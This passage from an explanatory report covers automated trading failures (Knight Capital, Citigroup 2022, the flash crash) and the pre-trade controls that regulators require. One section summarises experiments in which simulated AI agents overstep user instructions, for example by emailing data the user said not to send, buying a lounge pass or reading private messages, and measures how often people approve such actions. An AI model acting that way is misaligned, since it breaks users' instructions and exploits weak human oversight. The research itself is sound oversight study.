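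The failure also affected other investors. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, studied the stocks in which Knight had built up large positions. Prices moved about 4 percent during the failure, up where Knight was buying and down where it was selling, and took a day to return to normal. For over a week, institutions such as pension funds paid more to trade. Knight's chief executive had said the firm did not harm individual investors. The SEC found that some market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

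In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what the failure had cost it. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software and responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits could automatically block an order before it reached the market.

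## The rules that require automatic checks before an order reaches the market

The rule that Knight broke was less than two years old. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in November 2010 and required brokers to comply by July 2011. The EU's more detailed rules took effect in January 2018. Both deal with the conflict between speed and oversight in much the same way. People decide in advance how much a system may trade and on what terms, and software applies those limits to every order before it reaches the market.

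### Orders that no broker had checked

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund that wants to trade there sends its orders through a member, under that member's identifier. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers use the identifier to send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's own systems. In the most extreme version, called unfiltered or "naked" access, no person or program at the broker checked the orders first, though the broker was still legally responsible for all of them. According to the SEC's final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), some brokers simply accepted their customers' assurances that they had controls of their own.

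Customers liked the arrangement because it was fast and cheap and helped them keep their strategies secret. In an example from the SEC, an algorithm malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. If the customer's orders were limited to $1 million in total, an automatic check would reject the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began.

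The rule ended unfiltered access by requiring brokers to apply their controls before an order reaches the market. Some firms asked the SEC to exempt ordinary brokerage and firms' trading for their own accounts, since these seemed less risky. The SEC refused because software can malfunction no matter who owns the order. Knight's failure later supported that decision, since its router was handling ordinary customer orders through Knight's own systems, and a rule limited to unfiltered access would not have covered it.

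### What the software has to check

The rule requires two kinds of financial check. One caps total exposure, with a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for the broker's own trading. The broker is supposed to base a customer's limit on the customer's finances, business and trading patterns, and to record its reasons. The software must reject any order that would take the total over the limit.

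Keeping a running total across several exchanges is hard when orders leave within microseconds of one another. The SEC therefore lets a broker divide the limit among the exchanges. A fund with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each. The broker can't move unused credit between exchanges, so the fund couldn't send a $300,000 order to one exchange even if it had sent nothing to the other four. Dividing the limit simplifies the check but also blocks some harmless orders.

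Some firms wanted the software to count only completed trades. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they go out, because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure before the first reports of its trades come back. But market makers cancel most of their orders, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate their risk. As a compromise, the SEC let brokers count waiting orders in proportion to the likelihood that they will trade. If a tenth of a firm's orders normally trade, its broker might count $10 million of waiting orders as $1 million.

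This discount may be too large when an algorithm malfunctions, because it is based on ordinary days. A faulty algorithm may offer prices so favorable to other traders that most of its orders trade, and the real exposure could then be up to ten times the figure in the broker's system. The SEC expects brokers to monitor the accuracy of these models and adjust them, but years of accurate results don't ensure that a model will be right when the first serious fault occurs.

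The other financial check must catch mistakes by rejecting orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC's example of a manual error is a trader intending to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but entering an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Comparing the order's price with the market price would catch this error.

Duplicates are harder to recognise. The pension fund's algorithm sends about 1,660 identical-looking orders, all intentional. A check that blocked every repeated order would stop the algorithm almost immediately, while one that allowed 1,660 repetitions could let a serious fault run for some time. Several firms raised this problem during the rulemaking, and one asked the SEC to drop or clarify the requirement. The SEC kept it but said that brokers could consider each customer's type of business, trading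 patterns and history.

The SEC's rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but sets no dollar limits. A broker for individual investors can therefore choose very different limits from a broker for high-frequency traders. That flexibility is sensible, but it means a firm can have every required check and still set the limits too high to be useful.

Brokers must also block orders that would break other rules, such as orders for a share in which an exchange has halted trading. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, although they can look for fraud and manipulation later.

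### Who can change the limits

The rule puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" so that customers cannot loosen the limits that restrain them. Only the broker's own staff may decide to change the controls, though a customer can add tighter limits of its own.

The broker can write the software itself or buy it from an exchange or a technology company. The supplier can run the system on its own premises, as long as the broker can monitor it in real time and only the broker can decide to adjust it. The supplier must be independent of the customer. Some firms argued that sophisticated customers had risk software as good as anyone's, but the SEC replied that customers using their own software would in effect be policing themselves. It also refused to let brokers rely on a supplier's assurance that the software worked, even if the supplier was an exchange.

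The one exception is for checks that depend on knowing the customer. Orders often pass through a chain of brokers, and the one nearest the customer may know things that the last one can't, such as whether the customer is barred from trading a particular share. The last broker can hand over checks of that kind to another registered broker in a written contract. It cannot hand over the credit limits or the checks for mistaken orders, and it remains responsible for everything sent under its identifier.

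Each year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Some firms called this expensive and said it would distract supervisors from other work. Others suggested that the chief risk officer or an outside firm sign instead. The SEC kept the duty with the chief executive because it considered the risks large enough to need the most senior manager's attention.

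The signature depends on the quality of the review behind it. Knight's chief executive had signed only five months before the failure.

### Objections about delay and cost

The SEC received 47 comment letters on the rule. Nearly all supported its aim, but many disputed who should run the checks and how much they would slow trading. One commenter warned that the delay from requiring risk software independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" of some arrangements used by brokers and options traders. Another feared that slower checks on customers' orders would give a broker's own traders an advantage over those customers.

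The SEC argued that the potential losses were too large to leave the controls with customers, though it did not promise that the checks would add no delay. It also applied the rule to brokers' own trading, which removes the most obvious unfairness, that of checking customers' orders but not the broker's own. A broker with simpler checks can still give its customers an advantage of a few microseconds, so brokers have some reason to check as little as the rule allows.

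If exchanges rather than brokers ran the checks, every order on an exchange would go through the same check and face the same delay. Several commenters proposed this for some of the checks, and it is the better design if delay is the only concern. However, an exchange sees only the orders that reach it, so it can't tell how much a firm is trading elsewhere or whether the firm's router has multiplied a customer's order. The SEC encouraged exchanges to offer their own checks and allowed brokers to use them, but left the main responsibility with the broker.

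Other commenters worried that each broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC answered that the duty falls only on the broker with access to the market, so one set of checks is enough. It also exempted brokers that exchanges use to forward orders to other exchanges with better prices, because those orders have just passed the checks. But these brokers must still screen for mistaken and duplicate orders. This requirement matters because errors can arise after orders pass the checks, as they did at Knight.

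The SEC expected the rule to add minimal costs for careful firms, since they already had most of the controls. But some firms needed longer than planned, so in June 2011 the SEC (2011) postponed the credit and capital limits for all securities, and the entire rule for bonds, to give brokers time to develop and test their systems. The postponement ended in November 2011, so Knight was already required to comply with the full rule when its router failed in August 2012.

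### What the EU rules add

The US rule mainly covers the moment before an order reaches the market, while the EU rules cover an algorithm from its first test until someone switches it off. The EU rules are based on Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, which requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems with enough capacity, suitable limits and safeguards against mistaken orders. A technical standard called RTS 6 supplies the details, including most of the EU checks described at the start, such as authorisation of an algorithm's release by a designated person.

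The law defines algorithmic trading broadly, as any trading in which a program determines some aspect of an order beyond choosing the venue or processing the trade afterwards (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). This would exclude a program that only forwarded orders to the cheapest exchange, but include Knight's router, because the router decided how to split each order.

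RTS 6 is more specific about pre-trade controls than the US rule. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages their systems send to an exchange. The message limit can catch a system that is sending and cancelling orders in a loop without trading, which a limit on completed trades would miss.

The standard also requires a kill function that can cancel any or all of a firm's waiting orders at any or all venues. To make that possible, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. With this information, the firm can shut down a faulty algorithm and keep the rest running. Without it, a manager would have to stop the whole business and would probably hesitate to do so.

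The EU's five-second deadline for alerts, though quick by human standards, is slow for an algorithm. At Knight's average pace, five seconds would have added about $12 million in unwanted positions and cost about $850,000. If someone had then taken a minute to understand the alert and press the kill switch, the positions would have reached $160 million and the loss about $11 million, still far less than the actual $460 million. Losses on that scale show why the EU rules require automatic limits as well as alerts, since an enforced $2 million limit would probably have stopped the router before the first alert was due.

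Once a year the firm must assess its own systems and controls. Its risk staff write a report, its internal auditors (if it has any) examine it, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

The stress test covers the monitoring and the kill function as well as the trading system, which is probably its most useful feature. A test at double the usual peak could have exposed the lag in Knight's risk display. It would not necessarily have exposed the old code on the eighth server, because a system can handle a huge number of orders and still send the wrong ones.

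### Models that change a little at a time

Testing before release works best if the algorithm then stays the same, but firms regularly adjust some machine-learning models to new data. EU firms must test again after a substantial update, but a small adjustment may not count as one. If each nightly adjustment increased a model's typical order by 1 percent, no single change would look important, but after 70 nights the typical order would be about twice as large as when the firm tested the model.

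ESMA's February 2026 briefing warns about this problem with small recalibrations. A firm could address it by comparing each new version of its model with the last fully tested one, instead of the previous night's, and testing again when the accumulated difference passes a set threshold. Someone would still have to decide which differences matter. Changes in order size are easy to measure, but a change in how the model reacts to a sudden fall in prices might not show up in weeks of calm trading.

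ESMA issued the briefing because national regulators in the EU were supervising the same rules differently, particularly on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. The briefing drew partly on a joint review of pre-trade controls that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The briefing is not binding. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says firms do not have to explain publicly why they depart from it, but the law firm advises them to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

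RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. They must also stay in contact with colleagues who know the technical details, and either have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. A compliance officer should therefore be able to ask what a model learns from, what would make it trade more, and who would notice if it did, but doesn't need to be able to build it. With machine learning, the technical colleagues may not know the full answers either. Limits on orders still work then, because they don't depend on anyone understanding why the model chose a trade.

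### Why the EU AI Act's oversight duty does not apply

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires human oversight, which might seem to conflict with automated trading. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee an AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

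Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems classed as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes two specific to private finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Both can decide whether a person gets a loan or affordable insurance. Securities trading is not on the list, so Article 14 does not require a firm that trades with AI to have people oversee the system. The firm's duties to test, limit, monitor and stop its trading algorithms come from MiFID II and RTS 6, which apply whether or not the algorithms use AI.

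Classing trading as high-risk would probably change less than one might expect. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, but does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A trading firm with working alerts, trained staff and a kill function would already meet much of the duty. The largest addition would be that people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, which RTS 6 does not spell out. That could be difficult with a model that combines thousands of signals into one price forecast.

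### The detailed rules that the futures regulator dropped

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, also proposed detailed rules, called Regulation AT, in 2015. They would have required pre-trade controls at the trading firm, at the firm that clears its trades and at the exchange. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and keep their algorithms' source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena.

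The provision on source code caused the strongest opposition. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable possession, and firms feared that it would leak or that hackers would steal it from the government. They also thought three layers of controls were too many. In 2016 the CFTC reduced the layers to two and proposed requiring officials to get the commissioners' approval to see code, but opponents objected that this would protect firms less than requiring a subpoena.

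The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three broad principles in its place. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The exchanges decide which controls to use and how to set them.

Supporters argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that exchanges understood their own markets best and had already built good controls. Opponents, including Commissioner Rostin Behnam, objected that the principles required little that exchanges were not already doing. A regulator may also find it harder to prove that an exchange has broken a broad principle than to prove that a firm has missed a five-second deadline.

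| | US shares: Rule 15c3-5 | EU: MiFID II and RTS 6 | US futures: 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must run the checks | Broker with market access | Firm using the algorithm | Exchange |
| Testing before release | Not spelled out | Required, away from the live market | Left to the exchange's rules |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports | Alerts within five seconds | No time limit |
| Kill function | Not spelled out | Required | Left to the exchange |
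| Yearly sign-off | Chief executive | Senior management | None specified |

The CFTC's approach suits futures better than it would suit shares. A futures contract usually trades on a single exchange, which can see nearly all the trading in it, whereas a US share trades at many venues. But even a futures exchange can't see how a firm tests and installs its software. For example, no exchange could have known that Knight had missed a server when installing its software until the orders arrived.

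### Autonomous agents and the missing broker

The CFTC still prefers principles. Its chairman, Michael Selig, emphasised them when he presented the agency's plans in March 2026 (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*). J. Christopher Giancarlo, a lawyer, was a leading opponent of the source code provision as a CFTC commissioner and later chaired the agency.

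On 28 October 2026 the CFTC held a public forum on advanced AI in futures and other derivatives markets. One session covered agents that carry out transactions for their users and which CFTC requirements might apply to them. The agenda contained questions but no regulatory decision, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), and the announced panel included the heads of several technology and trading companies.

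In his speech, Selig described a refrigerator that buys groceries with rewards from staking Ether, which means locking up units of the cryptocurrency to help run its network. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used the example to ask whether the developer of such an agent should have to register, who is responsible for the agent's actions, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades. The present rules depend on regulators being able to identify each participant and its role. Selig expected agents to give small traders and businesses risk-management tools like those of large institutions, but warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*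 adds that he promised a "grounded" approach that took account of the risks, and that he asked the industry for suggestions.

When an AI agent sends an order to a US stock exchange through a broker, the order carries the broker's identifier and, under the SEC's existing rule, must pass the broker's limits. The broker is responsible for those controls whether a person, a simple program or a language model chose the trade. It has to know its customer, but it doesn't have to know how the agent reasons.

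An AI agent that holds its own cryptocurrency, such as one in a refrigerator, can sometimes trade directly with software on a public network, so no broker or other regulated firm checks the order first. This resembles unfiltered access before 2010, except that back then the exchange knew whose identifier was on the order. Regulators could require checks at the companies that supply the agents, which would cover individual trades, or at the points where users turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency. Checks at those points would limit how much money an agent could lose but would not stop it from making a bad trade with money it already had.

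Limits on each firm are a weaker answer to the warning about similar models. A thousand agents could each sell $500,000 of the same contract, staying within a $1 million limit, and together sell $500 million. A broker would see only its own customers' sales, so the exchange or the regulator would have to notice the pattern.

### Whether the rules prevent failures

Nobody has shown convincingly how many failures these rules prevent. The best-known failures under them are Knight's, under the US rule, and Citigroup's costly trading error in London in 2022, under rules that the UK had inherited from the EU. UK regulators fined Citigroup for the error. In both cases the firm's controls fell short of what regulators required, so neither is good evidence that the required checks don't work. The cases do show that a rule can be in force for some time before a firm's software complies with it.

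The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the UK's financial regulators, examined that gap in 2025 when it reviewed the algorithmic trading controls of firms that trade with their own money. It found that some firms had improved since its previous review in 2018, but others had weaknesses in areas such as the technical knowledge of compliance staff and the records of their testing. The review is useful evidence of how well firms follow the rules, but it cannot show how many accidents the rules prevented because it did not compare these firms with similar firms that were not subject to the rules.

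Such a comparison would be difficult. Serious failures are rare, so a few years without one might be luck. Trading technology also changed while the rules came in, and many firms probably improved their controls after seeing Knight nearly collapse, whatever the law required. A count of public incidents would also miss the most important cases, the orders that hard blocks stop, because these don't move prices or make the news.

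Firms have records that could help show how well pre-trade controls work. A control can log each order it rejects, and the firm can later work out whether the order was a mistake. If regulators collected these logs from many firms, they could estimate how many errors the controls stop and how large those errors would have been. They could also count the sound orders that the controls block, a drawback of oversight that firms often complain about but seldom publish figures on.

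## Citigroup, 2022: warnings that a trader could dismiss

The public record of Citigroup's trading error on 2 May 2022 is unusually detailed about what each control stopped, because two UK regulators traced the mistaken order through the firm's London systems. Their accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. Unlike at Knight, where nobody approved the faulty orders, a trader at Citigroup clicked to proceed three times.

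### How $58 million became $444 billion

That morning a client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. A trader on its Delta One desk, which deals in products that closely follow the price of shares or indices, set out to offset part of that exposure by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in PTE, the desk's order management system.

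PTE had one box for a basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth about $7,700, so PTE created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The data feed behind that field was down, so the software used a price of -1. It multiplied 58 million by -1 and displayed -58,000,000. The trader expected to see that number and so clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

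### What the automatic controls stopped

PTE's hard blocks on each stock's order, set at $2 billion and 200 million shares, stopped 58 of the 349 orders. Once the trader had dismissed the other warnings, PTE sent the remaining 291 orders to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system. CitiSmart rejected seven because of missing data or markets closed for the holiday, and passed 284 to the trading algorithm.

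| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Received by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators give different figures for the value that went through because of the seven refused orders. The PRA's summary uses $196 billion, the value that PTE sent to CitiSmart, while the FCA's press release uses $189 billion, the value that reached the algorithm.

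The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, and it worked as intended. It began at 08:56:40, and the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. In those 14 minutes the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries, or about $1.7 million a second, compared with about $2.5 million a second at Knight. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

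Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94 percent of the basket by value, although most of the suspended orders had already sold some shares. The staff assigned to monitor trading stopped none of the orders.

### 711 warnings in one window

PTE listed all 711 of its warnings about the basket in a single pop-up. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read the whole list. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, and chose to override.

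Most of the soft warnings concerned single stocks and appeared when an order was worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30 percent of the stock's usual daily trading volume. Only one concerned the value of the whole basket, which had a soft limit of $100 million. That warning was the most relevant to the actual mistake, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because of the missing market data.

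A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK". This pop-up did show the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

Citigroup already had evidence that its soft blocks were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate. That November a Delta One trader closed the same kind of pop-up and sent a basket with price limits that a software update had added by mistake. The trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, and Citigroup corrected the software but kept the pop-up.

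### The teams that should have noticed

Within six seconds of the algorithm starting, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The alerts did not stop any orders. They appeared on a screen that a team called the Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched, and showed that all the orders came from one trader.

That team was on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. Eight minutes before the trading began, it had handed over to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients. As prices fell, the covering desk answered clients' questions about the market, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but it did not pass on the 284 alerts. If someone there had reached the trader and the orders had stopped within a minute, the algorithm, at its average pace, would have sold roughly $100 million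 of shares instead of $1.4 billion.

A separate risk team watched for signs of disorderly trading in all the firm's markets. CitiSmart generated 234 alerts about orders it had suspended for sending too many messages, but the team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of them. The team emailed the covering desk about the other eight at 09:31, roughly 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. Nobody answered, and the team followed up four hours later.

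The trader found the error by chance at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a large and growing bet that shares would fall, when it should have shown that the desk stood to gain if they rose. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes, a quarter of the time that the algorithm was selling.

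### The limit that New York already had

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York used its own version of PTE, which had included a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. In 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have rejected the whole $444 billion basket before any order left PTE.

London added the block on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the error. Neither regulator says what it cost, but the firm had already built the block and used it elsewhere for nine years. It would not have delayed the order that the trader meant to place, because its $4 billion limit was about 69 times that order's value of $58 million.

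| Control in London | On 2 May 2022 | Later that month |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on basket value | None | $4 billion |
| Hard block on value per stock | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard block on share of a stock's average daily volume | None for orders sent to algorithms | 95 percent |
| Price move that suspends trading in a stock | 15 percent | 5 percent |

The old limit of $2 billion per stock was far too high for this business. The intended $58 million was spread over 349 stocks, or about $166,000 each, so an average order could have been 12,000 times too large and still passed. The block based on daily volume would have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup already had one for orders that went straight to exchanges, but not for those that went through its algorithms.

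Both regulators based their fines on revenue. The FCA started with 15 percent of the revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block, then reduced the amount by 45 percent, partly because of the firm's repairs and the PRA's penalty. The PRA started with 25 percent of the London Delta One business's 2021 revenue and reduced it by 20 percent. After a further 30 percent discount for settling, Citigroup paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

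### Why people accept wrong figures and ignore warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It may help explain why the trader relied on the field showing -58,000,000 when other fields on the screen showed $444 billion.

The study of 27 radiologists that EDPS cites measured how strong the effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists classified only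 45.5 percent correctly after a wrong suggestion, compared with 82.3 percent after a right one.

That comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline. Bad advice from an AI system made their diagnoses less accurate than no advice did. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. This makes the trader's case more troubling, because checking required only a glance at another field.

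People do not always defer to machines, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges in one trial followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and that some judges did better than the algorithm. A person who has information the system lacks can have good reason to overrule it. The trader knew the intended size of the sale, which PTE did not have, but nothing forced a comparison between the two numbers.

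Alert fatigue, in which people respond less as warnings multiply, fits the pop-up better. In hospitals and clinics, where researchers have studied it most, clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of computerised alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept each one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

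Ancker and colleagues found little support for two other explanations. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. If traders behave similarly, making a warning look new will help less than removing repetitive ones. PTE could have replaced hundreds of lines about single stocks with one line about the basket. However, the study was observational, and a low acceptance rate can also mean that many of the alerts were useless.

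Warnings can still improve decisions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials. Only 3 of the 13 reported whether patients did better.

### People approving an AI agent's actions

Recent experiments have tested whether better screens help people supervise AI agents. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each use one of four screens to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, an agent wanted to email an auditor a file containing hidden data that the user had said not to send.

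| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Sound actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding the user's instructions and a full log to the short description helped considerably and added a little over 20 seconds per decision. An order that an algorithm will spread over a whole day can easily wait that long. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Citigroup's final confirmation also stated a consequence, the $196 billion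 total, and the trader accepted it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of these seven. In a second group, an AI model handled eight routine actions and asked about the other ten. This group allowed 46 percent of the seven, so reducing the number of prompts did not make people noticeably stricter.

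A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. "Never" works like a hard block and "ask" like a soft one. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67 percent of the time. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. But the results suggest that people who can choose between hard and soft limits tend to choose soft ones and then approve most of the requests that follow.

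Both experiments were short and had no real money at stake. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period and found that as reviewers of AI-written code gained experience, they approved more of it and commented less, although the code may also have improved.

### When a hard block stops a sound order

Hard blocks also stop people who are right. In a trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, tested an alert that almost completely prevented prescribers from ordering two drugs that can interact dangerously. Clinicians who received the alert did not reorder the drug in 57.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual procedure. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts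 Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is the computerised entry of doctors' orders), Brian Strom, who led the study, said hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", for example when a drug that causes birth defects is prescribed to a pregnant woman.

In May 2018, a client was moving shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required matching orders to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

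The block had stopped a legitimate trade, but most of the damage came from a hurried repair by people who could see only half of the trade. Citigroup later programmed CitiSmart to check exchanges' limits before sending orders. When a deadline is close, a firm needs to decide in advance who can review a blocked order and what information they will see.

A basket that an algorithm will sell over several hours is an easier case. If a hard block stops a legitimate $5 billion basket, a second person can verify it in ten minutes, leaving most of the trading day to sell it. Prices may move during the check, but the firm can weigh that risk against the size of the errors it wants to prevent.

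Firms reduce false alarms by combining several kinds of limit. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* concludes from the two notices that UK regulators now expect hard blocks based on a basket's total value and, for each stock's order, its value, its share of average daily volume, and how far its price is from the market price. These limits catch different mistakes. A $200 million order might be routine for a very large company's stock but equal several weeks' trading in a small company's, so a volume limit can stop an order that a dollar limit would allow.

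Choosing the level of a hard limit still requires judgement. A $4 billion limit on baskets would stop a repeat of Citigroup's error, but would allow a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, nearly three times what the algorithm sold. A $100 million limit would catch many more errors, but would probably interrupt the desk often. A firm could examine its past baskets, set the hard limit just above the largest it normally trades, and require a second person to approve unusually large baskets below that limit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of drug safety systems, lists similar remedies for alert fatigue, including grading alerts by severity and requiring a written reason for overriding the most serious ones.

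Limits also need to change with the market. Citigroup's control on price moves originally suspended trading in a stock after its price moved 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff reasonably raised the threshold to 15 percent to avoid suspending sound orders. Nobody reviewed the change for two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, and the PRA found that the old setting would have significantly reduced the amount sold. An expiry date on the temporary setting would have forced someone to reconsider it.

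An automatic control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also disabled the router's block on duplicate orders. Four months later the router began sending orders for one share at about 600 a second, and sent more than a million before staff stopped it. The disabled control produced no alerts, and the exchange, not Citigroup, noticed the problem.

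## Halting the whole market: the 2010 flash crash, circuit breakers and proposed AI kill switches

Knight and Citigroup sent orders they did not intend, and better checks inside each firm would have stopped them. But prices can also collapse when every firm sends only orders it intends. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each has a program that sells if the price falls far enough. The first fund's program sells after a fall of 1 percent, the second's after 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent. If each sale lowers the price by another percentage point, an initial fall of 1 percent sets off all ten programs, for a total fall of 11 percent.

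Each fund has sent one order of normal size at a price close to the market's, so every order passes its broker's checks. No fund knows the others' settings, so none could have predicted the result. The exchange doesn't know the settings either, but it can see the price falling and stop trading.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

US markets collapsed in this way on 6 May 2010, in what is now known as the flash crash. CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the event in a joint report that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

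Prices were already swinging widely that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a further fall. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's algorithm had one instruction, to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute. It had no time limit and, unlike the pension fund's algorithm with its €49 minimum, no price limit.

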